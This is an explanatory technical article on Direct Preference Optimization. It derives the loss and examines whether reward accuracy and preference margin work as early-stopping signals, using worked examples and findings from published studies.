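# Reward accuracy and preference margin as early-stopping signals in DPO training

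## How DPO training works and what early stopping means

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older and more laborious method of fitting a model to people's preferences. Developers of open models still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models that relied on DPO or a variant, but considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

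Training a model with DPO for too long can make its answers worse, so anyone who runs it has to decide when to stop. The software logs two numbers that take little compute to produce and seem relevant to that decision: reward accuracy (how often the model has shifted toward the better answer of a pair) and preference margin (by how much). Whether they help depends on what DPO optimises.

### From imitation to comparison

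A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make each token of those answers more likely. This requires someone to write the good answers, and it provides no information about which of two imperfect answers is better. Comparisons provide that information, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge between two answers than to write an expert one.

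Each training example in DPO is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A toy example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a common DPO implementation, has the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut. One of the datasets in the original DPO experiments contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two replies and a label showing which one a human preferred.

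DPO uses two copies of the model. Training updates one, called the policy. The other, called the reference model, is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and DPO measures the policy's changes against it.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, DPO borrows an assumption from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards:

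$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities. The assumption is convenient but sometimes false. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

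### Deriving the DPO loss

Classic RLHF takes the pairs and fits a separate reward model to them, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It then lets the policy generate answers, scores them with the reward model, and updates the policy toward higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

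where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To compute it, one draws answers from the policy and averages $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, the log of how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Without the penalty the policy could wander off to answers unlike anything the reward model had learned to score, or collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

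The objective has an exact solution. Write the KL divergence out as an average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

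Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

That answer is useless as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably give. The trick in DPO is to read the equation backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

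$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers. It cancels. What remains is an expression for human preferences in terms of two language models, with no separate reward model anywhere. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, ask for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, and the DPO loss follows:

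$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. The symbol $\hat r$ stands for the implicit reward, which is beta times the log of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

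The margin for a preference pair is the difference between its two implicit rewards. DPO averages its loss over pairs in a dataset, whereas the RLHF objective averages over answers drawn from the policy.

### What beta does, and where the loss starts

Beta sets how much reward it takes to justify a given move away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 55% with beta at 5, 73% with beta at 1, and more than 99.99% with beta at 0.1. A smaller beta therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, which increases the risk of over-optimisation, where further training improves the measured quantity while the answers get worse. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarisation.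 Hugging Face's default is also 0.1.

By the same arithmetic, a margin of 1 at a beta of 0.1 means that the policy has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model. This shift is spread over many tokens, so if all of it falls on one answer of 200 tokens, the probability of each token changes by only about 5% on average.

How far a DPO run moves from the reference model depends on when training stops as well as on beta. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes DPO's KL distance as static, fixed by the data and by beta, which is right for the exact solution in the derivation. A real run, however, approaches a solution step by step, on a limited number of pairs. For a single pair, the loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never reaches zero, so a wider margin always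 lowers it further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured the KL divergence during training and found that it kept growing within a single pass through the data.

The value 0.693 also marks the start of nearly every DPO run. Before the first update the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is

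$$-\log\sigma(0) = -\log\tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

When the policy and the reference model start out identical, the DPO loss is about 0.693, the loss from giving each response in a pair a probability of one half. The starting model's quality doesn't affect this value, because the loss measures only change from the reference model. Hugging Face's implementation uses the starting policy as the reference model unless the user supplies another one, and it logs the loss averaged over ten steps by default, so the first logged value should be very close to 0.693. A first value far from that usually means that the two models differ, by design or by mistake.

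### Early stopping in supervised learning

Early stopping is much older than DPO. A neural network in training gets steadily better on the examples it trains on, but past some point it starts to fit their accidents, and its error on new examples rises. This is overfitting. The remedy is to keep some examples out of training as a validation set and to watch the error there. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, gives the textbook recipe:

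1. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and measure the validation error every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Go back to the weights from that previous check.

Going back requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one step of training.

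Real error curves rise and fall many times. One that Prechelt shows has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. Its lowest point is at epoch 205, so stopping at the first rise would have missed it. Slower rules continue training until the error has climbed a set percentage above its lowest value, or has risen several times in a row, and then return the best weights seen so far. Across 1,296 training runs on small networks, Prechelt found that the slower rules reduced the error on new examples by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. Even in this favorable setting, then, choosing a rule means trading computing time against quality, though a poor choice does little harm.

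Early stopping involves two decisions: when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of classifiers, concludes that a validation criterion can serve one of these decisions better than the other, and that the training loss, the final evaluation metric and the stopping rule should be chosen together. In DPO, a developer can easily make the two decisions separately by letting the run finish, keeping the intermediate checkpoints and choosing among them later. Hugging Face's default settings save a checkpoint every 500 steps, but they run no validation and do not reload the best checkpoint at the end, so a user who keeps the defaults gets the model from the end of the third epoch.

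Early stopping depends on a validation metric that measures what the user wants. Validation error does this for a classifier that sorts images or medical records, because it measures the classifier's mistakes on examples the network was not trained on. If those examples are representative, the estimate is unbiased, and the lowest point of the validation curve is a sensible place to stop.

### Why the recipe may not carry over

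A developer can set aside preference pairs in the same way and compute the DPO loss on them. This validation loss is a fair estimate of how well the policy, treated as a reward model, would rank new pairs from the same source. Prechelt's recipe would apply unchanged if the policy were used to rank answers, but a chatbot's users read the answers it writes.

A measurement is off-policy if it uses answers fixed in a dataset, and on-policy if it uses answers generated by the current policy. DPO's loss, reward accuracy and preference margin are all off-policy, for both training and held-out pairs. Often the policy did not generate any of the answers. In the original dialogue experiments, they came from a large language model whose identity Rafailov and colleagues did not know. A more recent recipe, which Lambert says Olmo 3 used, takes the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one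 from a weak model, for instance Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Even pairs sampled from the starting model become outdated, because the policy changes during training while the dataset stays fixed.

Off-policy measurement cannot fully explain the problem, because the validation loss in supervised fine-tuning is also computed on text the model did not generate, yet a lower loss there tends to go with a better model. This is likely because the supervised loss depends on the probability of good answers, whereas the DPO loss depends only on a gap between two answers. Both answers can become less likely while the gap widens, which shifts probability to other answers whose quality the loss does not measure.

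Evaluating the policy's own answers requires a judge, which is a person or model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In most DPO research, the judge is a language model such as GPT-4, which is cheaper than a panel of people but has its own biases.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's generated answer to a fixed opponent's. In the original summarisation experiment, for example, the opponent's answers were human-written summaries, and DPO's win rate was about 61%.

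Existing evidence suggests that the off-policy metrics and the win rate can diverge. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the win rate and either the DPO loss or reward accuracy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports DPO runs in which a higher validation loss went with a better win rate, so stopping at the lowest loss picked a worse checkpoint. The win rate can be monitored during training, although the same paper calls this impossible. The original DPO experiments include win rates at several points of a run. But monitoring takes extra work because DPO generates no text as it trains, so every point on a win-rate curve requires a fresh batch of answers and a judge to compare them.

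## How reward accuracy and preference margin are computed

The training code computes reward accuracy and preference margin from log-probabilities that the DPO loss already requires, so unlike a win rate, they need no newly generated answers or judge. For each preference pair, the code runs the policy and the reference model over both answers, which gives four log-probabilities. Computing the two metrics from these takes only subtraction, multiplication by beta, comparison and averaging.

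### From log-probabilities to logged metrics

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these can be above zero, so longer answers tend to have lower sums. For example, a 200-token answer in which every token has a probability of 50% has a log-probability of about −139.

The chosen reward $\hat r_c$ and the rejected reward $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers: beta times the change in each answer's log-probability from the reference model to the policy. A positive chosen reward means that the chosen answer has become more likely, not that it is good. The implicit reward leaves out the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which differs from prompt to prompt, so a chosen reward of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another says nothing about which answer is better. The margin of pair $i$, in which that term cancels, and the reward accuracy over $N$ pairs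 are

$$m_i=\hat r_{c,i}-\hat r_{r,i},\qquad \text{reward accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[\,m_i>0\,]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The margin also has a reading as a probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(m_i)$ is the chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer, as implied by the policy's rewards. Reward accuracy keeps only the sign of the margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a pair with a margin of 5.

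Most training libraries report these quantities under similar names. The table compares the logs of Hugging Face's trainer with those in Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's Tinker training service.

| Quantity | Hugging Face | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chosen reward | `rewards/chosen` | `chosen_reward` |
| Mean rejected reward | `rewards/rejected` | `rejected_reward` |
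| Mean margin | `rewards/margins` | `margin` |
| Reward accuracy | `rewards/accuracies` | `accuracy` |

In Twinkle, another training library, *DPOMetric* uses Hugging Face's names for the two rewards and reports the share of pairs where the chosen response has the higher reward as `accuracy`. The loss code in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, returns the two rewards with the loss, and a training script can compute the margin and accuracy from them.

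Metrics called "accuracy" don't all measure the same thing. Hugging Face also logs `mean_token_accuracy`, the share of tokens where the model's top guess matches the chosen answer, which doesn't compare answers. Thinking Machines describes `accuracy` as how often the model prefers the chosen response, which could also describe ranking accuracy. The documentation is too brief to settle which is meant, but the code would show how the metric is computed.

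The initial reward accuracy can also confuse people. Before the first update every margin is zero, and a strict "greater than" comparison counts ties as misses, so accuracy starts at 0% rather than the 50% expected from chance. However, rounding differences between the two models' outputs can produce almost any starting value.

### A worked example

Take three preference pairs and a beta of 0.1. The arrows run from the reference model's log-probability to the policy's.

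| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120 → −118 | −110 → −125 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 1.7 | 0.168 |
| B | −150 → −155 | −130 → −145 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| C | −100 → −104 | −105 → −107 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| Mean | | | −0.23 | −1.07 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

In pair A, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2, so its reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The rejected answer's log-probability fell by 15, so its reward is 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5. The margin is 0.2 − (−1.5) = 1.7. Of the three pairs, only A and B have positive margins, so reward accuracy is 2/3.

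The mean chosen reward is negative. Only pair A's chosen answer became more likely, and pair B's margin is positive because the rejected answer lost more probability than the chosen one. This pattern is common in real logs. According to Hugging Face's manual, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than making chosen ones more likely. Accuracy and margin alone don't reveal this, which is a good reason to plot the chosen and rejected rewards separately.

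The mean margin can also hide differences between pairs. A single pair with a margin of 0.83 would have a loss of 0.36, but the mean loss here is 0.43 because pair C's negative margin raises the loss more than pair A's wide margin lowers it. If further training raised pair A's margin from 1.7 to 4.7 and left the others unchanged, the mean margin would more than double, to 1.83. The mean loss would drop only to 0.37, and reward accuracy would stay at 2/3. A rising mean margin may therefore come entirely from pairs that the policy already ranked correctly.

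### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy measures change relative to the reference model. A different question is which of the two answers the policy itself makes more likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call the share of pairs it gets right the ranking accuracy:

$$\text{ranking accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)\ge\log\pi_\theta(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)\big]$$

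On the three pairs this is also 2/3, but for different pairs:

- Pair A is correct on both measures. The policy gives the chosen answer −118 and the rejected one −125.
- Pair B has a positive margin, but the policy still makes the rejected answer more likely, at −145 against −155.
- Pair C has a negative margin, but the policy still makes the chosen answer more likely, at −104 against −107. Training moved this pair in the wrong direction without moving it far enough to reverse the order.

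Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because a deployed model samples text from the policy, not from the ratio between the policy and the reference model. However, the probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length, so a thorough answer of 300 tokens will often rank below a poor one of 30. Reward accuracy removes much of this effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the same text. Chen and colleagues also say that they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

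Reward accuracy and preference margin don't describe what the policy will write. Pair A's chosen answer has a log-probability of −118, which is a probability of about one in 10<sup>51</sup>, and the rejected answer is even less likely. The policy will practically never produce either answer, whichever it ranks higher.

### How low the loss must go to fix a ranking

The two accuracies can differ because the reference model already had an opinion about each pair. Let $c$ be the strength of that opinion in favour of the rejected answer:

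$$c=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}$$

A positive $c$ means that the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Rearranging the margin separates the policy from the reference model:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}+c\right]$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first term in the brackets is at least zero, which is the same as $m\ge\beta c$. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, a minimum margin is also a maximum loss. That gives Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues, by which the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if

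$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_c,y_r)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For pair B, $c$ is −130 − (−150) = 20. With beta at 0.1, the pair is ranked correctly only once the margin reaches 2.0, where the loss is 0.127. Its actual loss is 0.313, so it is still misranked, though training has halved the gap from 20 to 10. Pair A started with a gap of 10 and needed a loss of 0.313 or less. Its loss is 0.168, so it is now ranked correctly. Pair C started out correctly ranked, with $c$ at −5, and would remain so at any loss up to 0.974.

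Both accuracies count the pairs whose loss is below a threshold. For reward accuracy the threshold is 0.693 for every pair, while for ranking accuracy it varies by pair and falls quickly as the reference gap grows. A reference gap of 50, which is only 0.25 per token over a 200-token answer, requires a loss below 0.007. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard to learn in this sense were substantially longer than the easy ones.

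### How well trained models rank pairs

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models on samples of 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Most of the models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On the test split of Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 46.5%, compared with 46.2% for the supervised model it started from. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised these scores to 50.9% and 49.5%. In the group's own training runs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss.

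Some of the results look worse than they are. Scores below 50% on raw log-probabilities are partly a length effect, because the chosen answer is usually longer. The scores of 1% to 4% on UltraFeedback are for putting four answers in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve about 4% of the time. Zephyr-7B-DPO did rank 79.6% of pairs correctly on a synthetic dataset, but its supervised starting point already ranked 78.9% correctly. Many of the models have no documented training data, so the datasets may not be ones they trained on, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the comparison between Zephyr's two versions fits the theorem well, since DPO can change the margins a lot without changing many rankings.

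A wrong ranking isn't always a failure of training, either. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues show that a policy which optimised the DPO objective perfectly would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For pair B, the right-hand side exceeds 1 only if more than 88% of raters prefer the chosen answer. If 80% do, the ideal margin is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$, short of the 2.0 needed for a correct ranking, so the perfect policy would misrank the pair. The formula also implies that a wider margin is not always better. However, most datasets record a single verdict per pair and the loss treats that verdict as certain, so in practice the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past 1.39.

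Chen and colleagues used a dataset with several human votes per pair to estimate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. Their estimate was 90% to 100%, depending on beta, while Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of those pairs correctly. The estimate is probably too high, because they assumed a true preference of 99.9% when all four raters agreed, and four votes can't establish that. But the gap is so wide that a more cautious assumption seems unlikely to close it.

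### When two readings are not comparable

A reward accuracy of 70% or a margin of 0.8 means little unless you know how it was measured. The simplest complication is beta, which multiplies every reward. If the policy in the worked example had the same log-probabilities but a beta of 0.5, its mean margin would be 4.17 instead of 0.83. Its reward accuracy would stay the same, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any margin.

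Dividing the margin by beta gives the shift in log-odds between the two answers, which is better for comparing how far two policies have moved. The undivided margin is better for comparing the preferences they imply. With perfect optimisation and 80% agreement among raters, the margin is 1.39 at any beta, but the log-odds shift is 13.9 at a beta of 0.1 and 2.8 at a beta of 0.5. Papers differ in which one they call the margin. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines it before multiplying by beta, so pair A would have a margin of 17. The paper also uses "reward margin" for a different quantity, the difference between two scores from a separate reward model.

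The reference model can change as well. Hugging Face has an option, off by default, that blends the current policy's weights into the reference model every 512 steps. Margins before and after an update are measured against different reference models, so a sudden drop in the curve does not necessarily mean that the policy got worse.

#### Length

Standard DPO adds up token log-probabilities, so a long answer can gain or lose more reward than a short one. Some variants divide by the number of tokens instead, which makes margins far smaller at the same beta and can reverse their sign. Suppose pair C's chosen answer has 200 tokens and its rejected answer has 80. The chosen answer lost 4 in total and the rejected one lost 2, but per token the losses are 0.020 and 0.025. After length normalisation, pair C has a positive margin and reward accuracy rises from 2/3 to 3/3, with no change to the policy.

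The literature is inconsistent about length normalisation. Djuhera and colleagues call the DPO objective inherently length-normalised, but the loss they give uses the probabilities of whole answers without dividing by length. Hugging Face offers a normalised loss called `sigmoid_norm`, but its manual defines the logged rewards without normalisation, so the loss and the logged margin may not match with that setting. Hugging Face also cuts sequences at 1,024 tokens by default, so the metrics cover only the beginning of longer examples.

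Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, encountered the length problem when they used language models to rank legal answers. Some of their preferred answers were brief refusals, and others were full explanations. With summed log-probabilities, most of the untrained models favoured the shorter answer. The group switched to per-token averages for its legal test set and rewrote training answers so that both answers in a pair had similar lengths. Ministral-8B scored 61.9% on that test after training on the original legal pairs and 81.8% after training on the length-balanced ones. One of their result tables labels the measure "reward accuracy", but in the terms used here it is ranking accuracy, because no reference model enters the score.

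#### Training batches and held-out pairs

Hugging Face records the same metrics in training and in evaluation. Training values come from the pairs in the latest batches, scored while the policy is still changing. After the first epoch, the policy has already trained on those pairs, so high accuracy may reflect memorization. Evaluation values come from a single fixed policy scoring held-out pairs, which it should not have seen.

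It is worth checking whether validation pairs also appear in the training set, because open preference datasets often reuse each other's data. Djuhera and colleagues found a substantial overlap between UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, a larger dataset built partly from UltraFeedback. Anyone who trains on TuluDPO and validates on UltraFeedback is partly measuring performance on the training set.

#### Label noise

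Reward accuracy treats the dataset's label as correct. Djuhera and colleagues tested that assumption by scoring both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. A dataset of code pairs, many of them made by inserting bugs into working programs, had fewer disagreements.

The remaining 20% to 30% are disagreements, but not all of them are labelling errors, because reward models also make mistakes. This one had UltraFeedback in its training data, which would if anything make it more likely to match those labels. A second reward model gave a similar spread of score differences on the two datasets where the researchers tried it. Some labels are also arbitrary, because UltraFeedback contains pairs in which both answers received the same score.

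The effect on reward accuracy can be large. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, and the policy's preferences match the true ones on a share $a$ of pairs regardless of which labels are wrong, then

$$\text{measured accuracy}=a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a policy that is right 90% of the time would score 70%, and a perfect one would score 75%. A held-out accuracy in the low seventies may therefore be close to the ceiling for that dataset. A training accuracy of 95% on the same data would mean that the policy has learned the wrong label for many pairs.

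#### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a finite set of pairs gives a noisy estimate. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $N$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 70% accuracy on 1,300 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±2.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Training values are much noisier. With Hugging Face's defaults on a single device (batches of 8 pairs, logged every ten steps), each log entry covers at most 80 pairs and has a standard error of about 5 points. This sampling error probably causes most of the jitter in a training-accuracy curve.

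Small test sets have the same problem. Franzone and colleagues found that Ministral-8B's score on one set of bar exam questions rose from 56.4% to 60.7% after DPO, but the 95% intervals overlapped (47% to 65% before and 52% to 69% after).

Requiring non-overlapping confidence intervals is too strict a test when two checkpoints of the same run are scored on the same held-out pairs. Pairs that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the checkpoints disagree on 100 of the 1,300 pairs, in roughly equal numbers each way, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{100}/1300$, or 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Saving each pair's margin at each checkpoint, and not only the averages, makes this paired comparison possible.

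## How accuracy and margin change during training

In a typical DPO run, reward accuracy rises early and then levels off, while the preference margin keeps growing throughout training. The margin can grow even when accuracy does not, because widening the gap on a pair the policy already ranks correctly still lowers the loss.

### Why the margin outgrows the accuracy

Each training step changes the policy's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one preference pair with margin $m$, Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give a gradient equivalent to

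$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\ell_c-\nabla_\theta\ell_r\big]$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. The bracketed term pushes $\ell_c$ up and $\ell_r$ down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

| Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 5.007 |
| −0.2 (pair C in the worked example) | 0.55 | 0.798 |
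| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1.7 (pair A) | 0.15 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight is the gap between the dataset's label, which DPO treats as 100% certain, and $\sigma(m)$, the probability implied by the policy's rewards. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar rule for single answers, under which a DPO step makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the model.

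Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct once its margin rises above 0, but the pair's gradient weight changes smoothly through that point. Just above 0 the weight is still close to a half, so most of the pair's margin growth comes after the pair is already counted as correct and no longer affects accuracy.

Suppose training used only one pair and its margin grew in proportion to this weight. The margin would never stop growing, but it would grow more and more slowly. If it took 100 steps to reach 1, it would take about 310 to reach 2 and about 5,600 to reach 5.

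Margins in real training runs can grow much faster than the one-pair calculation suggests. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass through harmlessness comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the mean margin reached 14.1. Training used each pair only once, so most of that margin must have come from updates on other pairs. If the rejected answers share a recognisable feature, an update on one pair widens the margin on all similar pairs. The Adam family of optimisers, which most fine-tuning uses, probably contributes too, because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. Shrinking gradient weights therefore slow training less than they do in the one-pair calculation.

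How large the margin becomes depends heavily on the data. In another single-pass run with the same beta of 0.3, the mean margin was only 0.9 on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Reward accuracy was 67.0% on those comparisons and 95.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A margin threshold for stopping that works on one dataset could be useless on another.

Bhandari and colleagues then trained each model on a second objective, still measuring margins against the original model. In one case they trained first on instruction following and then on honesty, using UltraFeedback pairs for both. During the second stage, the mean margin on the instruction-following pairs rose from 8.2 to 15.1, while accuracy rose only from 85.1% to 87.8%. The gap per token grew by 0.81 in the quarter of pairs that the policy already separated best, and by 0.11 in the quarter it separated worst.

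Training ran in stages, and the second used the first stage's final policy as its reference model. This reset every training margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, which may account for some of the growth.

Accuracy and margin can move in opposite directions. In one experiment that trained on helpfulness and then on harmlessness with PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. This can happen because a few large gains in margin can outweigh many small losses in the mean.

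On easy data, reward accuracy quickly approaches 100%. This happened in *SELF-EXPLORE*, where Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the DeepSeek-Math model on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. They suggest two reasons. The chosen solutions came from a version closer to the model being trained than the version that wrote the rejected ones, and the limited number of questions may have made the pairs easy to memorise. Training on pairs of whole solutions raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 34.8% to 34.9%, while training on pairs that isolated the first wrong step raised it from 34.8% to 37.7%. Reward accuracy converged to 100% in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell which data was better.

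### Few rankings change

Chen and colleagues examined which training pairs account for the falling loss. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds per model, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. They sorted these pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly.

The paper's main plot shows one five-epoch Pythia run. The loss fell and the margin rose steadily in every group except the pairs that went from correct to incorrect. The run had corrected fewer than 10% of its misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. Most of the progress was in widening the margins on pairs that were ranked correctly from the start.

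Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise. This accuracy was measured on training pairs, so the late improvement probably reflects memorisation.

Reward accuracy can rise much more in the same run because it also counts pairs like pair B, whose gap has narrowed without reversing. The 10% figure comes from one run on one dataset, but the wider pattern is better supported. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the pairs a policy ranked correctly tended to be the ones its reference model had already ranked correctly.

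### How validation loss can rise at constant accuracy

Validation loss depends on the size of each margin as well as its sign. Suppose the policy gets seven of ten held-out pairs right, and further training multiplies every margin by five.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the seven correct pairs | 1 | 5 |
| Margin of the three incorrect pairs | −1 | −5 |
| Reward accuracy | 70% | 70% |
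| Mean margin | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Mean loss | 0.61 | 1.51 |

Accuracy stays the same and the mean margin is much higher, but the loss is now more than twice the 0.693 of an untrained policy. Nearly all of that loss comes from the three misranked pairs, because a pair with a margin of −5 has a loss of about 5, while raising a pair's margin from 0 to 5 reduces its loss by less than 0.7.

When all margins have the same size, the loss is lowest when the implied probability equals the accuracy. The corresponding margin is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ at 70% accuracy and 2.2 at 90%. Validation loss should therefore reach its minimum at a smaller margin on noisy or difficult data than on clean data. If the loss rises after that point, the policy may only have become overconfident, without changing which response it ranks higher in any held-out pair.

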